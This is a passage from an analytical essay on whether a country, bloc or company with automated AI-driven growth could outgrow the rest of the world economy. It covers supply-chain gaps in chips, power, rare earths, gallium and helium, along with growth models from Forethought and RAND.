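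In its outlook, the IEA identifies several limits on growth: delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency does not expect companies to build them all. These are mostly shortages of capacity, which an automated workforce could relieve.

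Data centers' electricity use is projected to grow about 16% a year, which is fast for the power industry but slow compared with the growth rates in the case for a self-sufficient leader. If their use doubled every year from 2025, they would need about 15,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, half of what all the world's power stations generated in 2024. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, but an economy doubling every year would still soon have to build power stations as fast as it built computers.

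Bringing power to a data center takes much longer than putting up the building. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a data center takes two to three years to build and a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got its first large cluster of AI chips running in Memphis in 122 days. It saved time by moving into an empty factory and generating some of its own power with gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection.

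The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the United States imported about 80% of its large power transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, and that buyers waited about two and a half years for one. Only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel for their cores. Transformers are a century-old technology that American firms know how to make, so a leader cut off from foreign suppliers could expand production without new discoveries, though it would also need to enlarge the steel plant.

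China has fewer problems of this kind. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than twice as much as the United States, and added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which generates less electricity over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear power. China also makes more than 80% of the world's solar equipment. If the United States were the leader and wanted to expand its electricity supply quickly with solar power, it would at first have to import most of the cells, although it could burn its own gas in the meantime.

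China's weakness is fuel, since it imports about 70% of its oil and roughly 40% of its natural gas. The United States is the world's largest producer of both. Electric vehicles and domestic coal reduce China's need for imported oil, but chemical plants and aircraft are harder to switch away from oil.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors. Despite the name, they are fairly common in the earth's crust, but separating them from one another takes hundreds of chemical processing steps. China mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

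The United States mined about 12% of the world's rare earths in 2024, nearly all at Mountain Pass in California. Until April 2025 the mine's owner, MP Materials, shipped much of its concentrated ore to China for refining. The country had a deposit of the most common magnet metals but lacked the plants to refine them. Dysprosium and terbium, which magnet makers add so that motors keep working at high temperatures, are harder to source domestically because Mountain Pass contains very little of either. Most of the world's supply comes from clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar.

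China restricted exports of these and other minerals in several rounds:

| Measure | What it covers | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, and some battery materials and processing equipment | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
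| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States for uses that could be military | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling items with possible military uses to the American military | In force |

China suspended the October measures for a year after a meeting between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause by two months while trade talks continued, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later extended the suspension of export controls on gallium and related materials, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on military buyers stayed in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control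 on strategic metals* (2026).

China's export licensing rules of April 2025 cut its exports of rare-earth magnets to about a quarter of their year-earlier level by May, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Exports recovered over the summer as officials approved more licenses. A car needs only a few kilograms of magnets, so the episode showed on a small scale how the lack of a cheap import can stop production of something expensive.

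Buyers responded by looking for other suppliers and designing motors that use less dysprosium. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials and guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals, well above the market price. The guarantee protects new plants from being undercut by Chinese producers. The agreement should bring the company's magnet production to about 10,000 tons a year, with a new factory due to start in 2028.

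That would be enough for most American needs today but perhaps not for an automated economy. A common estimate is that a humanoid robot contains about 3.5 kilograms of rare-earth magnets. At that rate, ten thousand tons would supply fewer than 3 million robots a year, even if none went to cars or wind turbines. A country that built 100,000 robots in one year and doubled production annually would pass that number within five years. By then it would need more magnet plants, or the heavier motors without rare earths that some carmakers already use.

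Japan's experience suggests how long people take to diversify. After China held back rare earth shipments in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine and its refinery in Malaysia, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Its reliance on Chinese supplies fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. But Japan was trying to keep costs reasonable, and a country under full embargo would try harder.

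### Gallium needs no mine

Manufacturers use gallium in radar, power converters and the lasers that carry data between servers. Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains about 50 grams of gallium a ton, and refineries can extract it from the liquid in which they dissolve the ore. China makes about 99% of the world's raw gallium because its refineries installed the equipment to extract it, while most foreign producers stopped making it when prices fell. A plant in Stade, Germany, stopped in 2016.

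The United States uses about 20 tons of gallium metal a year. 400,000 tons of bauxite contain that much, so a refinery that recovered only a third of the gallium would need to process 1.2 million tons. The one large American refinery that turns bauxite into alumina, in Gramercy, Louisiana, can process more than that. It lacks a gallium extraction unit, which an automated workforce could build fairly quickly. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to support a plant in Western Australia that could extract 100 tons a year, five times American use.

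But the Louisiana refinery gets its bauxite from Jamaica, so making gallium at home would replace gallium imports with bauxite imports. Bauxite would be a safer import, since many countries sell it and a refinery can stockpile it. China also imports more than half of its bauxite, mostly from Guinea, so its power over gallium comes from its refineries rather than its ore.

### The war with Iran as a test

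In 2026 chipmakers lost a major source of two inputs, helium and fuel. They use helium, a by-product of natural gas, to cool wafers and flush out other gases. On March 2, two days after the American and Israeli war with Iran began, attacks forced QatarEnergy to stop producing liquefied natural gas. This disrupted about 30% of the world's helium supply, according to Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its gas.

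Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Chipmakers cannot quickly change suppliers because they need exceptionally clean gas and take months to approve a new source, as Scientific American explained. They also did not recycle helium, which had always been cheap enough to release into the air.

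Chip production nevertheless continued. In June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen no effect on production and that TSMC expected no significant one. Spot prices had more than doubled, but helium is such a small part of a chip's cost that chipmakers could outbid almost everyone else. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, so if supply fell by 30% and they kept buying their usual amount, other users would together get 40% less. Underground stores also held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

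By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). That month China, which imports most of its helium, temporarily banned exports to protect its own users (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that the helium shortage was still affecting other industries.

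Fuel was potentially a larger problem for Taiwan, which imports about 96% of its energy. Liquefied gas generates roughly half of its electricity, and the island stores only enough for 11 days. Taiwan bought about a third of that gas from Qatar in 2025, and the government later turned to coal and bought gas elsewhere, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market*. By May there had been no electricity shortage, and the government had secured enough gas through September, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

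Taiwan also had a 40-day coal reserve, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, and planned to raise the American share of its gas imports from about 10% to 25% by 2029. Chip plants would have been among the last to lose power in a shortage. But TSMC alone uses almost 10% of the island's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, so cutting power to households and other firms can protect it only to a limited extent. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* predicted that a long shortage would eventually cut chip production.

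The war shows that a rich industry can survive losing its largest supplier of an essential input if it has stocks and other sellers remain. A leader in autarky would have the stocks but could not outbid other buyers for foreign supplies. The United States is the world's largest helium producer, so an American leader would not need to worry about helium, but the same loss would be much more serious for China.

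### What the United States and China each lack

| | The United States lacks | China lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Little | The best design software |
| Lithography | Complete machines for the finest patterns | Such machines ready for production |
| Fabrication | Enough advanced plants, and TSMC's newest process | A process that matches TSMC's |
| Memory | Plants at home | The latest high-bandwidth memory |
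| Packaging | Plants at home | Capacity for the most advanced types |
| Power | Transformers, solar cells and faster grid connections | Oil and gas |
| Rare earths | Refineries, magnet plants and ores rich in dysprosium | Some of the ore, which comes from Myanmar |
| Gallium | Extraction plants and bauxite | Enough bauxite |
| Helium | Little | Most of its supply |

To make its own chips, China mainly needs knowledge and the United States mainly needs factories. Lithography is the main exception, because neither country can yet build a complete lithography machine for volume production. If the leading country's AI systems became excellent researchers before the country had many robots, those systems would be better suited to solving China's problems than America's. If the United States were the leader, it would have designs for a magnet plant or transformer factory almost at once, but would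 then have to wait for people to build it.

China is much better equipped than the United States to build things. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. A country with both China's factories and America's AI would have far fewer gaps in what it can make than either country has now.

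The American column also becomes much shorter if the leader is a bloc of the United States and its partners. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can together supply nearly everything in the rows on chips and many of the transformers. The bloc would still need more refineries for rare earths and gallium, more solar factories and a source of dysprosium. China has no comparable group of chipmaking partners, though it can buy oil and gas from Russia by land.

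### What automated workers could speed up

In 2025 Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, which builds chip plants, estimated that a plant takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. He attributed the difference largely to slower permits and less experienced builders. Automated crews as skilled as Taiwan's best contractors could work day and night and might well finish in under 19 months. They would still have to wait for a permit before starting, though a government determined to replace imports would presumably issue it faster.

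Getting the finished plant to work is harder to speed up. An advanced wafer takes about three months to go through the production line, so six full consecutive runs would take 18 months. Better simulations might reduce that to two runs, or six months, and engineers can test many individual steps without waiting for a complete wafer.

The leader has to develop its own lithography one step at a time. Suppose its researchers take two years to reproduce ASML's machine, a new factory takes another year to mass-produce it, and a chip plant takes a year to install and adjust the machines. The leader can construct the chip plant's building during the first three years, but it cannot add advanced chip capacity for four years. Its existing machines would keep producing in the meantime, as long as it could make their spare parts.

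Mines look like the slowest projects. The IEA found in 2021 that large mines took more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Construction took less than three of those years, and exploration and feasibility studies took most of the rest. Automated geologists and drilling rigs could examine many sites at once, so a country with suitable ore might open a mine in a few years. If the country has only low-grade dysprosium ore, its machines would have to move more rock and use more energy for each kilogram of dysprosium.

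The faster an economy grows, the less recycling can meet its need for minerals. Suppose robots last ten years and recyclers recover 90% of the dysprosium in them. An economy that doubles every 30 years could get about 71% of the dysprosium it needs for new robots from old ones. An economy that doubles every year would get less than 0.1%, because it would build about a thousand robots for each one it scrapped. It would have to find new ore, redesign its motors or buy the metal abroad.

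## The arithmetic of outgrowing the world from a given share

Even a leading economy that mined its own ore and made its own chips would have to grow faster than everyone else to outgrow the world. How long that takes depends on its starting share of world output and on whether growth speeds up as an economy gets larger.

### When growth rates stay steady

A leader with 25% of the world economy produces a third as much as everyone else together, and one with 99% produces 99 times as much. To get from 25% to 99%, the leader has to increase the ratio of its output to everyone else's 297-fold, which is a little over eight doublings.

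If growth rates stay constant, this ratio grows at the difference between them. The calculation is exact for growth rates in logarithms, a scale on which an economy that doubles every year grows by 0.69. If the gap between the two growth rates is g, the leader needs

years = ln(297)/g = 5.69/g

| Gap in growth per year | Ratio doubles every | From 25% to 50% | From 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 110 years | 569 years |
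| 0.04 | 17 years | 27 years | 142 years |
| 0.10 | 7 years | 11 years | 57 years |
| 0.23 | 3 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| 0.69 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 8.2 years |

Few large countries have sustained a gap of even 0.04 for long. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimated that Japan's share of world output rose from 3.0% in 1950 to 7.8% in 1973, which implies a gap of about 0.043 a year. Japan was catching up with richer countries by adopting their methods, which a leader at the technological frontier can't do. RAND's simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points, a similar amount.

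Full automation could produce much larger gaps in growth, even between countries with the same technology. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal economies that could each grow by 0.80 a year if they reinvested everything. One does and the other reinvests half, so their growth rates differ by 0.40, and after two years the first produces about twice as much. With that gap, a leader that started with 25% of the world economy would pass 99% in about 14 years just by consuming less. But a country that reinvests everything leaves its people nothing to live on, and Binder expects rivalry to push other countries to reinvest most of their output too.

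A head start, by contrast, raises the ratio only while it lasts. Binder calculates that two extra years in an economy that doubles annually mean four times the production. If a leader with 25% automated two years before everyone else, and the others barely grew in the meantime, its share would rise to 57%. It would stay there once the others had automated and were doubling just as fast. To reach 99% this way, the leader would need a head start of more than eight years.

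### Growth that speeds up with size

Forethought's main argument is that a large economy may grow faster because it is large. The leader would then pull away from smaller economies even if they had the same technology and reinvested just as much.

For most of history, extra output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this loop to help explain why the world economy grew faster and faster over the past 10,000 years. The loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, since more output no longer led to more workers. In the leading countries, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

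Full automation would restore the feedback loop, because output could buy machine workers. The 2021 report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) concluded that growth of more than 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

Buying more machine workers makes growth fast, but it does not by itself make growth accelerate. In Binder's calculations, growth is proportional to size: if machines worth 100 can produce another 70 worth in a year, machines worth 1,000 can produce another 700, and both economies grow by 70%. Two countries with the same methods and the same rate of reinvestment would therefore keep their shares of world output forever, whatever their sizes. Size matters only if the larger economy also improves its technology faster, because it does more research or learns from making more machines.

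Forethought's simplest model is the equation used earlier for recovery times:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is starting output and kY is the growth rate, so k measures how much growth each unit of output produces. Suppose the leader produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, they do not trade, and both have a k of 0.0005:

| Year | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate at that moment |
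|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

Very little seems to happen for twenty years. The leader's share then rises by almost 30 percentage points in thirteen years, because the leader's growth rate has increased tenfold by year 30 while the rest of the world's has risen only from 2% to 5%.

The lead can also be measured in years. Suppose two economies follow the same path and the leader's output is 50% larger. At 3% growth, the smaller economy needs 14 years to reach the leader's current size, so the leader is 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as both accelerate, but the same gap in years becomes a larger gap in output. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the other economy.

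Size probably affects growth less than the model implies. By Maddison's estimates, the world economy was about 28 times as large in 1973–2001 as in 1820–1870. If growth had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 0.9% a year to about 26%. It rose to 3.1%, so the growth rate doubled roughly once for every three doublings of output. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because population stopped growing in proportion to output, a link that machines would restore.

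But studies of falling production costs point to a similar number. *The Industrial Explosion* cites an estimate that the aggregate economy must double its output three times to halve its costs, and predicts that robots will need between one and five doublings. Halving the cost of a robot doubles how fast robots can multiply. If growth doubles once for every three doublings of output, the leader in the example has only 64% of world output when the rest reaches 100, compared with 86% in the table. Its share still rises, but its output has to grow almost 16,000-fold before that share passes 99%, compared with 196-fold under Forethought's equation.

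### Where the 50% threshold comes from

Countries that trade with one another share much of what makes them grow, including ideas, suppliers and customers, so Forethought treats them as a single economy. If the leader has 25% of world output and all the other countries trade with one another, the leader is the smaller economy, at 25 against 75. By the time the other countries' combined output has grown tenfold to 750, the leader's has reached only 36, and its share of world output has fallen below 5%.

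Starting with more than half of world output protects the leader against any combination of other countries. It could outgrow them from a smaller share if they were divided. Suppose the other 75 consisted of five blocs of 15 that did not trade with one another. When the leader had grown from 25 to 250, each bloc would have reached only 33, and the leader would have 60% of the total.

The threshold also depends on whether k is the same everywhere. Let L be the leader's output and R that of everyone else. Their growth rates are k(L) × L and k(R) × R, so the leader gains share if

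k(L) × L > k(R) × R

Once this is true it stays true, because the faster-growing side increases its own growth rate by more. If the leader's k is a times that of the rest, it needs a starting share above 1/(1 + a):

| Leader's k compared with the rest's | Share the leader must exceed |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as high | 33% |
| 3 times as high | 25% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |

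A leader could have a higher k because it has better AI, better robots or a higher rate of reinvestment. But cutting off trade might lower its k, because the leader would lose foreign ideas and some efficient suppliers. If this halved the leader's k and left everyone else's unchanged, even 60% of world output would not be enough for it to outgrow the rest of the world.

The leader can outgrow the rest of the world with only a temporary technological advantage. If it starts with a 25% share and a k four times as high as the rest's, it matches the others' combined size after growing ninefold, while they grow threefold. If its k is ten times as high, it matches them after growing about fourfold, while they grow by less than a third. Once ahead, it can keep widening its lead even if the others copy all its technology.

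No country has half of world output today, but Forethought points out that a bloc might. It puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, which add up to 50.5%. At 3% growth, a bloc with 50.5% of output is only eight months ahead of the rest of the world with 49.5%. For an eight-month lead to make the bloc's output 99 times the rest of the world's, output would have to double about every five weeks. The bloc would also have to stay together, even though a majority of its members could later outgrow the others in the same way.

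The bloc's majority also depends on measuring output at market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, the same members' share of world output is less than 40%. The adjusted figure is arguably the better guide here, because a cheap currency does not reduce the number of robots a Chinese factory can build. China also does about 30% of the world's manufacturing, nearly twice the American share.

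### What limits on growth do

Taken literally, the equation for the leader that starts at 60 gives infinite output a third of the way through year 33. Growth has to slow before then, and the result depends on whether the limit is on the speed of growth or the size of the economy.

A limit on how fast output can grow does not shorten a lead, but it reduces the share of world output that the leader gains from it. If output can never double faster than every five years, a lead of 14 years amounts to 2.8 doublings, and the leader ends up with 87% of world output. To reach 99%, its output would have to double about every two years. That rate is within the range that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for today's production methods, so a leader 14 years ahead would not need exotic technology to get there. With a lead of six months, output would have to double about every four weeks to reach the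 same share.

A limit on size is more damaging because it gives everyone else time to catch up. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that energy, rather than raw materials, will be the main limit on Earth, because producing much more energy than the planet receives from the sun would make Earth too hot to live on. It assumes that machines could use 5% of incoming sunlight, or about 10^16 watts. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, so energy use could grow about 500-fold.

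If energy use rose in line with output, the leader that started at 60% of world output would pass 99% before reaching the energy limit under Forethought's equation, because total output would need to grow only about 120-fold. With the weaker effect of size, total output would need to grow about 9,500-fold, and the leader would reach the energy limit with about 93% of world output. More efficient machines would raise the limit, but they would have to become about 19 times as efficient for the leader to reach 99%.

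Forethought expects the leader's growth to stop once it reaches the limits of technology and other countries to then catch up, which could reverse the leader's gains in share of world output. If every country eventually had the same technology and output depended on the sunlight that fell on its land, the United States would produce about 6% of world output, because it has about 6% of the world's land. A leader that wanted to keep its position would have to use its temporary lead to gain control of resources outside its borders.

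The leader might have enough time to do so, because it could become dominant long before it reached 99%. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Presumably they say 30 years because output has doubled about that often. At a growth gap of 0.10 a year, a leader that starts with 25% of world output would produce twice as much as everyone else together after 18 years, but would need 57 years to reach 99%.

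But twice the output does not always mean better technology. India's economy is several times as large as Switzerland's, but its technology is not decades ahead. Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between economic size and power. The American economy is about twelve times as large as Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia. A much more advanced leader might find a way to disable such weapons, but we cannot work out when from the growth arithmetic.

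### Britain and the route to half of world output

The United States would have to double its share to cross the threshold alone. Forethought uses Britain as a guide to how far a technological leader can rise. Britain's share of world output grew from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, the American share of world output would be about 70%. The same increase would take China from 20% to two thirds.

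Maddison's estimates, which are rougher for the years before 1820, show how Britain's share changed along the way:

| Year | Share of world output | Share of world population | Income per person (world average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 2.5% | 3.6 |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 2.5% | 3.2 |
| 2001 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.3 |

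Much of the rise came before the Industrial Revolution. From 1700 to the peak in 1870, British output grew by a factor of 3.3 relative to the rest of the world's, and the same increase would take the United States to 53% of world output. Measured from 1820, the factor is 1.8 and the American share would be 38%, so whether the United States passes the threshold depends on the starting date.

Population growth also accounts for about half of the eightfold rise. In an automated economy, machine workers could take the place of that extra population and multiply far faster than British families did. This is the best reason to think that a new leader could repeat in years or decades what took Britain centuries. But multiplying machine workers raises the leader's share only while other countries can't build them at the same rate.

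Britain also rose by trading. Its mills used raw cotton that Britain could not grow, most of it from the American South, and sold more than half of their cloth abroad. When the American Civil War cut off those supplies, many mills in Lancashire closed or shortened their hours, and by the end of 1862 about half a million people in the cotton districts depended on relief. Britain bought more cotton from India and Egypt, so it still depended on imports.

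None of this rules out the first part of Davidson's route, in which the leader keeps trading until it passes 50% of world output. But Britain gained share by specializing in goods it could sell to others, and a leader that grew the same way would reach 50% with an economy built around foreign suppliers and customers. It would then have to replace them to keep outgrowing the rest of the world on its own.

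An eightfold increase is also harder for a country with an already large economy. In 1500 the rest of the world's economy was almost 90 times as large as Britain's, so Britain could multiply its sales and imports many times without running out of trading partners. Today the rest of the world's economy is only three times as large as that of the United States. Forethought expects manufacturing to shift abroad early on, which would also add to other countries' output.

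No country in Maddison's tables has had more than about a third of world output. India had 33% in the year 1 and China had 33% in 1820, mainly because so many people lived there. Even with its whole empire, Britain controlled only about 24% in 1870, and half of that was India, which it had gained by conquest rather than by growing faster. By 1913 the United States produced more than twice as much as Britain. The British case is reasonable evidence that a technological leader can gain share while it trades, but poor evidence that it can reach 50% or keep growing faster than others without trade.

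### Whether a single company could do it

Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would have to automate AI research before its rivals did. It might then turn this lead into a monopoly by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging competitors. Since AI would by then do nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, the company would control almost all of it.

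It would still need factories, machines and infrastructure. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output. Even $1 trillion a year would not buy enough of it, so the company would have to start with a small stock of machines and have them build more. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of capital. It passes $400 trillion during the ninth doubling:

| Doubling time of the company's capital | Growth of everyone else's capital | Time to overtake |
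|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 9 months |
| 3 months | None | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | None | 8.6 years |
| 1 year | Doubles every 2 years | 17 years |

The company has to finish before a rival develops equally good AI. Davidson gives it nine months, so its capital would have to double every month. He at first thought this unlikely, because he expects physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI. He later thought it more plausible, because the race would start after AI had rapidly improved its own software and become far more capable than the first AGI.

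Accelerating growth would also shorten the time needed. If the company's capital started with a doubling time of one year, and its growth rate doubled each time the capital grew eightfold, it would pass $400 trillion in 3.7 years. With the same acceleration, passing $400 trillion in nine months would require an initial doubling time of 2.4 months. Both calculations still assume that nobody else's capital grows.

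A trillion dollars is a plausible amount for an AI company to spend. By late 2026, Anthropic alone had committed to spending $895 billion on computing power. But such commitments are spread over years and pay for the use of computers, which cannot make steel or machine tools. An AI company would have to buy those from other firms, which might demand a large share of the profits or wait for a rival to make a better offer.

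It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help others catch up. But a company is subject to a government. Officials would see a private firm acquiring more industrial capacity than the state, with obvious military uses, and could tax it, break it up or take it over. Davidson's scenario requires the company to hold them off from the start of its AI monopoly until it has most of the world's capital.

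### Resources in space

A leader could also gain by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest such resource is sunlight, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Using all the sun's energy would allow output to grow about a billionfold, or 30 more doublings, if raw materials did not run out first.

Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader has 90% of world output when growth on Earth stops. If it does nothing, other countries copy its technology and catch up. But if it first takes 90% of the solar system's resources, the other countries together will have only a ninth as much to work with, even after they match its technology.

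Space might also increase the leader's share, but only if those who arrive first can take a larger share of space resources than their share of world output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the rest have 40%, both send equipment into space in proportion to their output, and the equipment doubles every year until it fills the solar system. If they start together, the leader ends up with 60% of the equipment. If the leader starts two years earlier, it gets 86%, and with a head start of about six years it gets 99%. If the equipment doubled every month, a six-month head start would be enough to reach 99%.

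Other countries would have strong reasons to stop the leader from taking the resources of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory there but is less clear about who may use the energy and materials. Countries that expected to be shut out could launch their own equipment early or threaten to destroy the leader's. The leader might promise to respect their independence on Earth, and Forethought thinks the leader might be able to make that promise credible.

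Expansion on this scale would also require factories to be far more self-sufficient than any factory on Earth needs to be. Suppose the leader launches a 100-ton seed factory that can make 99% of its own parts by weight and must get the other 1% from Earth. After ten doublings, it would have needed about 1,000 tons of parts from Earth. After 30 doublings, it would have needed about a billion tons, which is more than half the weight of a year's world steel production, and these would be the parts that are hardest to make.

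## A model of when an economic lead grows and when it fades

A leader would need years to outgrow the rest of the world, during which other countries would try to catch up. They might copy the leader's AI until its lead disappeared, or the leader might use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models this contest between a leader and a single follower, each of them a country or a bloc.

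Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead reinforces itself and keeps growing, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. The term echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but describes only the economy, so a leader could have such an advantage and still be unable to force other countries to do anything.

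### Three gaps that feed one another

The model assumes full automation, and the leader can be ahead in three ways. Its technology may be more productive (T), its economy may use AI more widely (D, for deployment), and it may have more chips, data centers and power to run AI on (H, for hardware). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. T′, D′ and H′ are the yearly changes in these gaps:

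| Equation | What changes the gap |
|---|---|
| T′ = φ + λ₁T + β min(D, H) | A temporary head start, the technology gap's effect on itself, and learning from AI in use |
| D′ = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ max(D − H, 0) | A temporary head start, wider use of better AI, the follower's adoption of AI, and hardware shortages |
| H′ = ψ + μY + λ₃H | A temporary head start, investment paid for by higher income, and the follower's own building |

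Y is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, Y equals T + D. If hardware is short, Y equals T + H, because AI can't produce anything without hardware to run on.

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. At −0.14, the gap halves in five years. Sytsma assumes that λ₂ and λ₃ are always negative, so gaps in deployment and hardware tend to close. But λ₁ can be positive, making a lead in technology self-reinforcing, when better AI speeds up the development of still better AI by more than copying helps the follower.

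A lead can also grow when λ₁ is negative. Suppose T and D are both 1, and each would shrink by 0.2 a year if left alone. If β and ρ are 0.3, each gap also adds 0.3 a year to the other, so both grow. If β and ρ are 0.1, both shrink. With plentiful hardware and a negative λ₁, the general condition for a growing lead is

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side of the condition is how strongly technology and deployment feed each other, a loop Sytsma calls a flywheel. The right side is how strongly diffusion closes the two gaps. Once the condition holds, the lead grows very quickly because the gaps are logarithms. Each time a gap doubles, the ratio squares, so a leader that is twice as productive becomes four times and then sixteen times as productive.

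When hardware is short, a different loop can dominate. Higher income pays for more hardware, which lets the leader use more AI and learn more from using it. If investment responds quickly, this loop makes a lead grow when βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). For example, if λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, β has to be above 0.2. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader if the leader can afford to relieve its own shortage faster than the follower can.

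### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing the strength of each feedback at random from a wide range. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which each of its three gaps could widen by up to 1 a year. At that rate, its technology would be about seven times as good as the follower's after two years. In half of the runs, investment responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half, capital built up slowly out of savings.

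| Head start | Lead fades, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

If both sides have the same population and the leader's income per person is a hundred times the follower's, the leader produces 99% of their combined output, enough to outgrow the world in Davidson's sense. If the leader has only a fifth as many people as the follower, the same income gap means it produces 95%.

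A longer head start put the leader further ahead but hardly changed how often its lead faded. In these equations, whether a lead fades depends on the strength of the feedbacks, not the size of the lead. The model therefore has no threshold like Forethought's 50% of world output. Slow capital delayed large gaps more than it prevented them.

In the remaining runs, 16% to 38% depending on the scenario, the lead was still growing after 20 years but had not reached a hundredfold. Sytsma counts these as decisive advantages too, although the leader's income averaged only about 30% higher than the follower's. Many countries have had a lead of that size over their neighbors and later lost it.

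Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 (4%) reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel of technology and deployment alone. A shorter article by Sytsma with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to that gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

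With Sytsma's ranges, the condition for the flywheel holds in about 86% of the draws without self-reinforcing technology. The flywheel was still rare because the leader's use of AI usually outgrew its hardware before the flywheel had produced a large gap. Physical capacity therefore largely determined whether a lead in AI became a lead in income, even in a model with only one kind of hardware.

### When the follower tries to stop the leader

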